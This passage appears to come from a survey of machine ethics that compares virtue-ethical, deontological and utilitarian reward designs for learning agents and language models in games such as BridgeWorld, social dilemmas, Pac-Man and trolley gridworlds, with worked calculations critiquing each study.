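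The lack of consequences also removes some ulterior motives. If an apology earned three points, a player could apologise for the points. A player who knows the apology earns nothing must have some other reason, though it might still be curiosity or a wish to play someone kinder or crueller than oneself. But on a first playthrough, players usually don't know which choices will matter later, so they may still apologise in the hope of a reward.

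### Courage and generosity in BridgeWorld

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built a simulation in which agents' traits guide their acts and the results change the traits. In a tragedy of the commons, people who each follow their own interest ruin something they all depend on. In Stenseke's version, BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island with four outer islands, only one of which has food at any time. Each day every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way. An agent that finds food gains 1.25 units of energy, and every agent uses 1 unit a day.

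Agents can make three requests of each other, and the response to each depends on one virtue. *Honesty* determines whether an agent tells another where the food is, *generosity* whether it shares food, and *courage* whether it tries to rescue someone from the water. Each virtue is a number from −1 to 1. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and shares if its generosity is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the stream, which is a random number in the same range. The chance of success falls from 100% when the stream's strength is −1 to 0% when it is 1, and a failed rescue drowns both agents.

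These rules give courage a mean, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that only one agent is close enough to help and that every stream strength is equally likely:

| Courage | Attempts a rescue | Expected deaths per fall |
|---|---|---|
| **−1 (cowardice)** | Never | 1 |
| **0** | When the chance of success is above one half | 0.75 |
| **1 (recklessness)** | Always | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

An agent with a courage of 0 attempts a rescue in half of the falls. These attempts succeed 75% of the time on average, and each failure kills two agents, so an attempt leads to an average of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 deaths. Each fall without an attempt leads to one death, so the overall average is 0.75 deaths per fall. The best value of courage is exactly halfway between the extremes only because of the odds Stenseke chose. If failed rescuers usually survived, the best value would be closer to recklessness.

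Honesty fits the scheme less well, because BridgeWorld never punishes an agent for being too honest. Stenseke acknowledges that the scale is unconventional, since Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement, while honesty in BridgeWorld may be "simply good".

Stenseke's general design has six parts. An input network identifies which virtue a situation calls for, a virtue network selects an action, and the agent carries it out. An outcome network then classifies the result. A reward system compares that result with the agent's idea of *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing, and a learning system strengthens or weakens the virtue that produced the action. The input network, outcome network and learning system are meant to provide practical wisdom. BridgeWorld uses a much simpler version, in which each virtue is a single adjustable number and the type of request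 determines which virtue applies. The agents never have to work out whether a situation calls for courage or generosity, and their virtues never conflict.

What the agents learn depends on how Stenseke defines flourishing for them. For example, if an agent values only its own interest and has a generosity of 0.3, the learning system counts each gift of food as a loss and lowers the agent's generosity by 0.1. After three gifts its generosity is 0, and it stops sharing. An agent that values praise becomes more generous, because others praise it for sharing. A third type mixes selfish and selfless aims. When agents die, new ones replace them, usually with the average of two other agents' virtues. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a *moral exemplar*, an agent with the same aims that had achieved them more successfully.

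These are the average death rates over ten runs of 1,000 days each:

| What agents count as flourishing | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (no learning)** | 2.45 | – |
| **Their own interest** | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| **Praise from others** | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| **A mix of selfish and selfless aims** | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Learning made selfish agents worse than agents that learned nothing, and good examples of selfishness made them even worse. Praise helped only a little, because agents attempted hopeless rescues and gave away food they needed. An agent trained on praise also resembles the trader who is honest for the sake of his reputation.

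The model could be called consequentialist rather than virtue-ethical, since outcomes drive the learning and Stenseke measures success by deaths. Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. That is true, but many consequentialists also want people to act from good habits, and they judge those habits by their results. A virtue ethicist needs an account of flourishing that makes generosity part of a good life, and Stenseke supplied that account as a reward. Stenseke concedes that counting deaths can leave out values such as justice and respect.

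### A preset policy as a role model

In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues thought that a virtuous agent needs some motive besides its reward. They proposed *affinity-based* reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets a policy in advance and the agent loses points for straying from it. For an honest agent, this policy might favour honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. Maree and Omlin had already used the method to give investment programs different personalities. All the programs tried to maximise profit, but a conscientious one preferred property and an extraverted one preferred shares.

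The agent maximises

J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is the expected reward and L is the average squared difference between the agent's probability of taking each action and the preset probability. The weight λ controls how much the difference matters. The virtue rewards of Tennant and colleagues replace an agent's ordinary payoff, whereas this method keeps the payoff and adds a pull towards a role model.

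Vishwanath and Omlin used the method to train a simulated immigration officer in a simple setting inspired by *Papers, Please*. The preset policy favoured honest and compassionate acts, such as refusing bribes. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the officer's behaviour moved towards the preset policy as λ increased, whether the risk of arrest was high or low. Vishwanath and Omlin say the experiment resolved only one moral dilemma and offered few actions.

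The healer's choice shows what such an agent learns. Suppose the healer can choose only A or B, the reward is the number of survivors, and the preset policy keeps the promise 80% of the time. Let p be the probability that the healer breaks it. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Expected reward.** A saves one person and B saves five, so E[R] = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 5 = 1 + 4p.
2. **Distance.** The probability of breaking the promise differs from the preset one by p − 0.2, and the probability of keeping it differs by the same amount in the other direction. The average of the two squares is L = (p − 0.2)².
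3. **Objective.** J = 1 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2)².
4. **Maximum.** J is highest when 4 = 2λ(p − 0.2), which gives p = 0.2 + 2/λ.

The healer breaks the promise with probability 0.6 when λ = 5 and 0.3 when λ = 20. The probability approaches 0.2 as λ grows. Below λ = 2.5, the formula would give a probability above 1, so the healer always breaks the promise.

The healer with λ = 20 has a stable tendency to keep promises, but the formula sets only how often it breaks them, not in which cases. Seven out of ten patients in exactly Ana's position got their medicine, and nothing about her case explains why she didn't, because the program made the equivalent of a random draw. A promise-keeper may also break a promise now and then, but for a reason that applies to the case, such as an emergency.

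Even if the preset policy always kept the promise, the agent's best policy would still break it with probability 2/λ, which is 0.1 at λ = 20. The philosopher John McDowell has argued that a virtuous person doesn't weigh every temptation against duty, because some considerations are *silenced* and give the person no reason to act. Vishwanath and colleagues mention another measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that comes closer to this. It becomes infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the preset policy gives a probability of zero, so no reward could make the agent take that action. But a designer who sets the probability to zero has done much the same as deleting the action's arrow from Bench-Capon's diagram.

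### Fog of Love

A designer can give the lapses some pattern by making the preset policy depend on the state. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that an officer with a sick relative might lean towards bravery half the time, and one with a dying relative more often. Vishwanath and Omlin tested a state-dependent version in a simulation based on *Fog of Love*, a board game about a couple. Each agent has targets for its satisfaction with the relationship and for some of six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. In each of 100 scenes, both agents choose among three options that raise or lower these scores, and they usually gain satisfaction if they choose the same one.

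Vishwanath and Omlin use a preset policy to give an agent an affinity for gentleness. If the agent hasn't reached its gentleness target, the policy gives a probability of 0.6 to an option that would bring it closer and 0.2 to each of the others. Ordinary agents reached 39% of all their targets. When each agent in a pair had an affinity for one trait, the pair reached 58–63% of all targets and 98–99% of those for the favoured trait. When one agent had affinities for all six traits and its partner had none, the figure for favoured traits was 86% in one arrangement and 98% in the other. The researchers attribute the lower figure to conflicts between traits, since the same option can help one and harm another.

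These agents learn lasting tendencies, but it is hard to call them virtues because the targets are random and can be negative. An agent with a gentleness target of −3 is pushed towards *less* gentle options, yet counts as a success for gentleness if it reaches that target. The overall success rate is also a poor guide to character. Two agents trained to lean towards option 2 reached 69% of their targets, more than any pair trained on traits, although the contents of option 2 were random in every scene. They succeeded largely because they kept making the same choice and so satisfied each other.

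Vishwanath and Omlin defend their use of the word "virtue" with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's theory that virtues belong to social practices. Chess, for instance, calls for strategic imagination, and medicine for compassion. On this view, an agent could have the virtues that *Fog of Love* calls for. But MacIntyre's chess player comes to value what is good about chess, while the agent pursues a numerical target. The researchers accept that current AI can't reflect on whether it is using its virtues well, and they leave that reflection to the engineers.

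### Can anyone write virtue down?

Some philosophers would expect any such list of targets to fail. According to the *uncodifiability thesis*, no set of general rules captures what a virtuous person knows. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argued that mechanically applying any moral code, however carefully written, would be plainly wrong in some cases. He thought no code could replace a virtuous person's perception of what matters in a situation. Rosalind Hursthouse similarly doubts that ethics could supply a procedure that anyone could follow correctly, whatever their character. She thinks virtue ethics still offers guidance, in rules such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is unjust", but someone has to understand honesty to apply the first rule. A kind child who hides a painful truth knows the rule about kindness but misapplies it.

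This objection is serious for a programmer who writes rules by hand, but machine learning offers a reply. People learn to recognise a face without being able to state a rule for it, and a neural network can do the same. Stenseke describes networks by Marcello Guarini that learned from examples, without explicit principles, to sort actions into permissible and impermissible. If moral perception is a skill of this kind, programmers don't have to write rules for it.

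The reply succeeds if the thesis is only that people can't state the rules in advance, since a system can learn without being given them. It fails if the thesis is that no mechanical procedure could always give the right answer, because a trained network is still a mechanical procedure, even though nobody wrote it by hand. McDowell's argument seems to need only the first claim, since it concerns what a person could formulate.

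A learning agent also needs something to learn from, and the designer still has to supply much of it. Stenseke had to specify what counts as flourishing, and Vishwanath and Omlin had to write a preset policy. A designer could use examples of good people instead. Govindarajulu and colleagues have formalised a version of this in which an agent repeatedly approves of another's actions, comes to admire that agent, and then imitates how it acts in similar situations. But someone still has to decide which actions deserve approval. Stenseke reports the worry that an imitator can be only as virtuous as its model, and answers that a student sometimes surpasses the teacher, for instance by having better judgment. People can do this, but an agent that only copies the exemplar's numbers, as in BridgeWorld, has no judgment of its own with which to improve on them.

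### Testing whether a trait persists

Ghasemi and Crowley criticise the two usual alternatives to virtue, which are constraints and a single reward. Constraints can guarantee that an agent complies with a rule without giving it any lasting habit, and a single reward hides conflicts between values. They want researchers to test dispositions directly, by training an agent and then changing its circumstances. In an *incentive flip*, behaviour that used to be rewarded no longer is. In a *partner swap*, the agent meets different partners. A disposition counts as retained if the agent keeps acting the same way. Ghasemi and Crowley haven't run these tests, but the healer's formula shows what such a test might reveal.

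If breaking the promise saves g more people than keeping it, the same calculation gives p = 0.2 + g/(2λ), with p kept between 0 and 1. The table shows the probability of breaking the promise after training in three situations. In the first, another healer has already treated the strangers, so breaking the promise to Ana would save nobody.

| Situation | g | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
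| **Strangers already treated** | −1 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| **Five strangers** | 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| **Twelve strangers** | 11 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.255 |

By Ghasemi and Crowley's standard, the healer with λ = 100 has the most durable character, because its behaviour hardly changes. But it abandons Ana almost one time in five when doing so helps nobody. A person with practical wisdom would respond to the news that the strangers were safe and ignore a bribe. A useful test therefore has to separate changes that should affect the agent from changes that shouldn't, and deciding which are which takes some of the judgment the test is supposed to detect.

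The researcher also has to let the agent keep learning after the change, or at least observe the new incentive. If the policy is frozen and the state doesn't include the size of the bribe, the agent will behave exactly as before, and its honesty will seem incorruptible.

Tests of this kind could also show something about an agent's reasons. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest several ways to examine its decisions. One is to model causes and consider what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. Another is to split the agent's estimate of an action's value into parts to see how much each reward contributed.

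If the two healers are simulated agents, the first method can distinguish the one who treated Ana because of the promise from the one who treated her because she was rich. A researcher runs each policy again with Ana poor and the promise unchanged, then with Ana rich and no promise. The first healer treats her only in the run with the promise, and the second only in the run where she is rich. This works because a policy also contains what the agent would do in cases that never happened. The test identifies the feature that the choice depends on, but a healer that checks a marker named "promise" before handing over the medicine would pass even if it had no idea what Ana was owed or why.

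## Running the three theories in the same game

The simulated agents described so far mostly ran in different games. Agents can drown in BridgeWorld but not in Pac-Man, for example, so we learn little about virtue ethics and deontology by comparing agents from the two games. To see what difference a theory makes, a researcher has to run each theory in the same game.

### The ant and the grasshopper

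Bench-Capon makes this comparison on paper, using the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The state records whether each character is alive, how much food each has (none, enough or a surplus) and whether it is summer or winter. In summer each character works or plays. Those who play enjoy it, but they have no food in winter and must ask a worker for some. Working gives no pleasure but produces a surplus, which the worker can eat at a feast or give to someone who would otherwise die.

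The scenario raises two moral questions: whether to work or play in summer, and whether a worker should share food with a player in winter. Bench-Capon gives these answers:

| Approach | Work or play? | Share or refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialism** | Work, because survival matters more than the pleasure of play | Refuse, perhaps after forgiving a first or second offence, because feeding players encourages others to play |
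| **Deontology** | Work, because a rule against playing keeps the community out of the state where nobody has food | Refuse anyone who broke the rule, but feed anyone who had permission to play |
| **Virtue ethics** | Work, because playing is irresponsible, imprudent or selfish | Refusing shows justice and waiting for a second offence shows tolerance, but a worker who agreed to share must keep the promise |

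The theories agree almost completely, partly because Bench-Capon gives them the same starting points. If pleasure were the only good, a consequentialist would have a case for playing, since Bench-Capon finds that only play produces a net gain in pleasure. To avoid this result, he borrows the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food before company and company before self-fulfilment. The virtue ethicist uses the same hierarchy. A character is selfish if it puts its own need above someone else's more basic one, and altruistic if it does the opposite. The deontologist's rule also comes from considering what happens if everyone plays.

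All three theories need more history than the state contains, because a grasshopper who idled all summer and one taking an agreed year off both appear as "winter, no food".

The theories give different verdicts when something happens that the designer didn't foresee. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun, and the ant refuses to share and gets shot. A consequentialist says the ant chose wrongly, though perhaps excusably. A deontologist says the ant followed the rules and died a martyr. In Bench-Capon's version of virtue ethics, an ant that thought the grasshopper was bluffing was foolish but not unethical.

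Bench-Capon thinks the virtue-ethical agent would cope best with the gun threat, because it chooses by weighing arguments and can accept new ones from others, including "if you refuse, I will shoot you". But this advantage comes from how the agent is programmed rather than from virtue ethics, because a consequentialist agent that could revise its forecast after hearing the threat would cope just as well.

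### Moral rewards in three social dilemmas

Tennant and colleagues ran the comparison with learning agents in 2023. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used two games that each remove one of its temptations. In the volunteer's dilemma, both players do badly if nobody volunteers, so a player has no reason to fear cooperating alone, but greed still tempts each to leave it to the other. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each may settle for a hare for fear that the other won't help. These are the payoffs, with the cooperator's first where the players differ:

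| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

There were six types of agent, which differed only in their reward for each round:

- **Selfish:** its own payoff.
- **Utilitarian:** its own payoff plus the other player's.
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.
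- **Virtue (equality):** 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff).
- **Virtue (kindness):** 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
- **Virtue (mixed):** the average of the equality reward and a kindness reward scaled down to 1.

Each type of agent played against every type, including its own, in 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. The agents moved at random at first and gradually relied more on what they had learned.

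In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated, so they got 3 points a round with each other and 1 point a round against the selfish agent, which got 4. The equality agent ended in mutual defection in every run against the selfish agent and in half its runs against another equality agent, and it exploited the cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. With much longer training, it slowly became cooperative too.

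In the other two games, the same four types always cooperated, while the selfish agent's behaviour changed with the payoffs. It reached mutual cooperation with them in over 40% of runs of the volunteer's dilemma and over 55% of runs of the stag hunt.

### Why the moral agents agreed

The payoffs explain most of this. Each cell below gives an agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma for cooperating and then for defecting:

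| Agent | Against a player who always cooperates | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 3 or **4** | 1 or **2** |
| **Utilitarian** | **6** or 5 | **5** or 4 |
| **Deontological** | **0** or −5 | 0 or 0 |
| **Kindness** | **5** or 0 | **5** or 0 |
| **Equality** | **1** or 0.4 | 0.4 or **1** |

Cooperating always raises the total by 1, so the utilitarian agent cooperates whatever the other player does. Against the selfish agent it gets 1 and its opponent gets 4, but their total of 5 is more than the total of 4 they would get if both defected. The utilitarian agent is exploited, but its choice is correct by its own standard. In the other two games, cooperating raises the total by 1 or 5, depending on the other player's move.

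The equality agent gets a reward of 1 whenever both players make the same move, so mutual defection earns it as much as mutual cooperation, and it has no reason to cooperate with someone who always defects. Even the worst outcome of the volunteer's dilemma, where both players get a payoff of 1, earns a perfect equality score. Two equality agents ended up with that outcome in 40% of runs.

The deontological agent cooperated with the selfish agent in every run, which is harder to explain. Against a player who always defects, it gets 0 for either move. Its estimates of the two moves' values also start equal and stay equal, because it can always avoid later penalties by cooperating. So its reward gives it no reason to prefer cooperation. Most likely, the program breaks ties by choosing the first move on its list, and cooperation is listed first.

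The deontological and kindness agents produced totals as high as the utilitarian agent's and more equality than the equality agent did. Tennant and colleagues take this as a sign that these agents reached their moral goals without harming others. The similar outcomes also mean that a researcher can't use these results to tell one theory from another. A program that had no moral theory and cooperated every time would have matched the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents in all three games. To show that an agent has captured a theory, a researcher needs a game in which the theories recommend different moves.

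A small change to the prisoner's dilemma would be enough. Suppose a player who betrays a cooperator gets 6 instead of 4. The total is then 7 when exactly one player defects, 6 when both cooperate and 4 when both defect, and the rewards favour these moves:

| Agent | Against a player who always cooperates | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | Defect (7 beats 6) | Cooperate (7 beats 4) |
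| **Deontological** | Cooperate (0 beats −5) | Either (0 and 0) |
| **Kindness** | Cooperate (5 beats 0) | Cooperate (5 beats 0) |
| **Equality** | Cooperate (1 beats 0.29) | Defect (1 beats 0.29) |

Now no two agents have the same pattern. The push in Rosen and colleagues' trolley environments separates agents' priorities in a similar way.

### A Pac-Man who may have to kill

For the master's thesis *Top-down approach to compare the moral theories of Deontology and Utilitarianism*, Rawal (2019) designed a version of *Pac-Man* in which the two theories disagree. The maze has one ghost and one piece of fruit, and Pac-Man needs 370 points to clear the level. The dots are worth 170 in total, and the other 200 can come from rescuing the fruit or killing the ghost. If the ghost reaches the fruit first, Pac-Man can clear the level only by killing the ghost.

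The deontological Pac-Man has a duty to rescue the fruit and may never kill, so it loses the level if the ghost gets the fruit. The utilitarian Pac-Man kills the ghost in that case. Rawal counts 870 points of happiness for clearing the level and 600 points of pain: 200 for the ghost's death, 200 because the ghost trapped the fruit and 200 because Pac-Man failed to rescue it.

The last two items describe the same event, which has already happened by the time Pac-Man decides whether to kill, so neither should affect the choice. The relevant values are 870 for clearing the level, −870 for failing to clear it, and −200 for the ghost's death. Sparing the ghost would have the higher total only if its death subtracted more than 1,740. This utilitarian therefore values winning a level at more than eight times the ghost's life, a judgment about Pac-Man and ghosts that Bentham's theory doesn't supply.

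The thesis doesn't report the number of games or the success rates, and Rawal wrote both agents' responses to a lost fruit as explicit rules, so it is better read as a worked example than as an experiment. It does show that the utilitarian program can't plan far enough ahead to kill the ghost early when it blocks the way to the fruit, even though doing so would save the fruit and win the level.

### Is it deontology to penalise defection?

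The deontological reward used by Tennant and colleagues does partly resemble deontology. It ignores the payoffs and depends on what the other player did earlier, roughly as a duty of gratitude or fair dealing would. An agent that cares only about future welfare has no principled reason to treat past cooperators differently from past defectors.

But the duty is oddly narrow, because the agent may betray someone who defected last round even if that player is now cooperating. Tennant and colleagues cite Kant, but the rule is a norm of conditional cooperation from research on human behaviour, and the agent never tests whether everyone could act on it. The agent's only reward is the penalty for breaking the rule, so it gives up no reward by keeping it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent would still keep the rule if breaking it brought a large gain.

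The boundary between duty and virtue is also unclear. The "kind" agent gets 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Subtracting 5 from both rewards would give 0 and −5 without changing the agent's best policy. This is the deontological penalty without the condition about the previous round, so the "kind" agent follows a stricter rule than the "deontological" one. Tennant and colleagues partly acknowledge this by classing kindness as an internal norm and equality as a consequentialist virtue, and they describe all their agents as "very simplified forms of ethical systems". They also use the term "norm-based", which is a more accurate name for the deontological agent.

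A later paper, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), added a "malicious deontological" agent, which gains 5 points for defecting against a past cooperator. It follows a norm just as faithfully as the original deontological agent, and the two formulas differ only by a minus sign. We recognise one of them as a moral duty because of the rule's content rather than its form, and the designer has to justify that content by some other means.

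### When agents choose their partners

The same experiment showed differences that did not appear in the two-player games. Each population had 16 agents of nine types: the selfish agent, four cooperative or equality-seeking ones and their four opposites. Eight agents were of one type, and the other eight types had one agent each. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the others' last moves, picked a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma.

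About 70% of players ended up cooperating in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, compared with about 60% in populations with a deontological majority. The deontological agents themselves cooperated almost every time, but they tended to pick aggressive partners, who exploited them.

The reward may explain this strange preference. The agents move at random 5% of the time, so even a fully cooperative agent defects by accident in about 2.5% of its games. With a partner who has just cooperated, the deontological agent loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points this way. With a partner who has just defected, it loses nothing, because its rule only forbids defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. An agent that only wants to avoid breaking this rule therefore does best by choosing partners who have just defected. A utilitarian agent has the opposite incentive, because it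 gets the highest total with another cooperator.

The selfish agents learned to cooperate most among equality agents, the least cooperative of the moral populations. Equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, and the selfish agents cooperated at close to the same rate. Among utilitarians, the selfish agents cooperated about 10% of the time, presumably because a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner who cooperates regardless.

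### Training a language model on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi applied the rewards to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025). They described a prisoner's dilemma without naming it, called the two moves "action1" and "action2", and asked the model to get as many points as possible. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the other player 0. The model trained for 1,000 episodes against either another model in training or tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move.

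The study compared the game's own payoffs with a utilitarian reward, a deontological penalty of 3, and a combination of the payoffs and the penalty. Only the combination makes the agent weigh its duty against its own payoff. Defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does, so a penalty of 3 is enough to deter it, but the same penalty would not deter defection that gained more than 3 points.

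Against tit for tat, the model trained on payoffs learned to defect. The utilitarian and deontological versions learned to cooperate. The version with both rewards cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against a cooperator. A model trained on payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward partly unlearned its selfish strategy.

The models were then tested on four other games, with new names for the moves. One was a coordination game in which players sometimes have to defect to get the highest total. The utilitarian model did badly there because it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total, and it cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. It also broke the deontological rule against defecting on a cooperator as rarely as the model trained on that rule, because it almost never defected.

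The deontological model transferred better. It rarely defected against a cooperator in any game, and it mostly defected against defectors, which its rule permits. Its defection against defectors is some evidence that the earlier deontological agent's cooperation with them didn't come from its reward.

Part of what the models carried over to the test may have been a preference for certain action labels. Cooperation was "action1" in training and "action3" in the test, so a model that always chose the lower number would seem to have kept its values in the new game. The models' behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the training labels. But a preference for low numbers can't explain the deontological model's behaviour, because its choice depended on the other player's last move.

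*MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the training and test games are too similar, and the training too long, to prove that a model has generalised. It also notes that Lu and colleagues, who trained a model on the *homo moralis* formula, worked only within particular games.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) partly answers this objection. It reports that training a model only on numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. The improvement appeared only after repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited the model's ability, and not after two-player games of reciprocity. This may be because a player can do well enough in a two-player game by responding to the other's last move, while contributing to a common pot makes the effect on a group matter.

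This is much stronger evidence of transfer than another two-by-two game would be. It still doesn't show which theory the model learned, because a consequentialist, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would all welcome fewer harmful actions.

### Moral settings and hidden victims

Other researchers have tested language models without any moral training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 no explicit goal and counted cooperation as the moral choice. In games with moral settings, average cooperation ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In neutral versions, the same two models cooperated 0% and 32.8% of the time. All nine cooperated more in the moral settings, and less when a low payoff could end the game early.

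In the privacy setting, a model plays the head of one of two AI companies, each of which can gain an advantage by misusing personal data. If neither company does this, they split the new users evenly. If only one does, it gets 75% and its rival gets 25%. The companies' combined profit is the same in both cases, so the utilitarian reward of Tennant and colleagues would not fall when only one company misuses data. The story includes the welfare of the people whose privacy the company violates, but they aren't players and the payoffs don't count their welfare.

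Most models cooperated most often when two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, and least often in the privacy setting. If they had been counting victims, they would more likely have done the reverse, since a dishonest report harms one partner and a privacy violation harms many users. A duty to keep agreements fits the pattern better. But the researchers point out that the players are partners in the contract setting and competitors in the other two, so the models may just treat partners better. A version with two competitors who had signed a contract would help separate these explanations.

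### How a review sorted the field

Direct comparisons between theories are rare. In their 2024 review of reinforcement learning and machine ethics, Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics at all, and that few teams shared a test environment. The review sorted the papers by the theory that most influenced each algorithm:

| Category | Entries |
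|---|---|
| **Consequentialist** | 12, including one paper listed twice |
| **Deontological** | 12 |
| **Virtue ethics** | 4, including the proposal for affinity-based agents |
| **Values of human experts** | 13 |
| **Unspecified** | 5 |

These figures are a poor guide to what researchers believe. Most of the papers don't state a theory, and the reviewers counted a paper as consequentialist if it contained no explicit rules or norms. Some of the consequentialist entries may therefore come from researchers who had no view and used a reward because reinforcement learning requires one.

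The review also places similar systems under different theories. It lists MACHIAVELLI as consequentialist, although its labels cover broken promises and theft, and lists the work of Ammanabrolu and colleagues on the Jiminy Cricket games as deontological. Four other papers, all by one team, use a game in which agents find rubbish in their way and must learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. The review classifies two as consequentialist and two as deontological.

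## Combining theories that disagree

A designer who can't settle on one theory can build several into the same program and combine their verdicts. The program can add up the theories' scores, hold a vote, rank the theories in a fixed order, or choose a theory to suit each situation.

### Rosqvist's Scale of Morality

*Decision theory based model of game morality* (Rosqvist, 2017) proposes a method for strategy and role-playing games in which a designer or player scores each moral choice before play begins. According to the summary in Tampere University's *The Ethics of Choice*, the method uses two scales that run up to 100. The deontological scale measures how well a choice follows a set of rules, such as the golden rule, and the consequentialist scale measures how good the outcome is. Averaging the two scores gives a third rating, which is meant to represent rule consequentialism.

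Suppose a designer applies this to the healer's choice. Keeping the promise is worth 80 of the deontological points and not stealing is worth 20. The option with the most expected survivors gets 100 points for its outcome, and the others get proportionally fewer.

| Option | Rules | Outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: treat Ana | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| **B**: treat the five strangers | 20 | 100 | 60 |
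| **C**: steal more doses | 0.8 × 80 = 64 | 96 | **80** |

Stealing (C) has the highest average, although A scores best on one scale and B on the other. This isn't absurd, since C comes second on both. But if the promise and the ban on theft are worth 50 points each, the averages for A, B and C become 60, 75 and 68, and B wins.

The average represents someone who is half convinced by deontology and half by consequentialism better than it represents a rule consequentialist, though Rosqvist says the model conforms to rule consequentialism. A rule consequentialist uses consequences only to choose the rules, which is why the healers in the town of 100 keep their promises even when breaking one would save more people. The average counts the outcome of the individual act directly, so a good enough outcome makes up for breaking a rule. The rules also needn't have anything to do with consequences,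 since a designer could take them from Kant or scripture without changing the calculation.

### Credences and units

Philosophers call that state of mind moral uncertainty. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted the idea to simulated agents. The designer gives each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and the credences add up to 1. They could come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. Each theory also assigns every action a score, its *choiceworthiness*. The simplest way to combine them is to pick the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

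V(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + …

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is that theory's score for action a. Since V is a single number, an agent can learn to maximise it like any other reward.

The theories' scores may have no common unit, which would make them hard to combine. Suppose the healer is choosing between A and B, with a credence of 0.4 in consequentialism, which counts survivors, and 0.6 in deontology, which subtracts 2 for a broken promise.

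| | A: treat Ana | B: treat the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialist score** | 1 | 5 |
| **Deontological score** | 0 | −2 |
| **Weighted sum** | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = **0.8** |
| **Weighted sum, deontological units doubled** | **0.4** | 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4 |
| **Majority vote, with either unit** | **0.6** | 0.4 |

Doubling the deontological scores reverses the weighted verdict, even though the doubled scores represent the same view: they rank every option, including every gamble, in the same order. The choice of units doesn't affect the majority vote, because each theory's whole credence goes to its highest-ranked option.

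Ecoffet and Lehman found the same problem in a trolley gridworld. The agent walks around a small grid while a trolley moves towards X people, where X is between 1 and 10. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley hits one bystander instead. The utilitarian score is −1 for diverting the trolley and −X for doing nothing. The deontological scores are −1 and 0, because only harm that the agent causes counts. With equal credences, the weighted sum is higher for diverting when X is above 2. If the designer writes the deontological −1 as −10, X would have to be above 11, but it is at most 10, so the agent never diverts the trolley.

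Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that there is a correct exchange rate between the number of people harmed and the agent's part in harming them, but they accept that others may think one exists and is merely hard to find. A researcher could ask people what an agent should do when it is unsure which ethical theory is right, and infer from their answers the exchange rate they use. A deontologist could still say that rate was wrong.

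### Voting and its costs

When theories share no common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence. In their first method, *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each theory and is trained to maximize the total score by that theory's standard. Each learner has the same fixed number of votes for the whole episode and casts some of them for or against each action at every step. The program multiplies each learner's votes by its theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

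The learners soon learn to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, each puts all its votes on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether the trolley is heading for two people or ten. When the agent faces two trolley problems in a row and the second might matter more, the learners save some votes, and the outcome depends partly on the stakes.

Nash voting also rules out compromise. In another gridworld, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Diverting has the second-best score under both theories, but Nash voting never selected it, apart from minor glitches.

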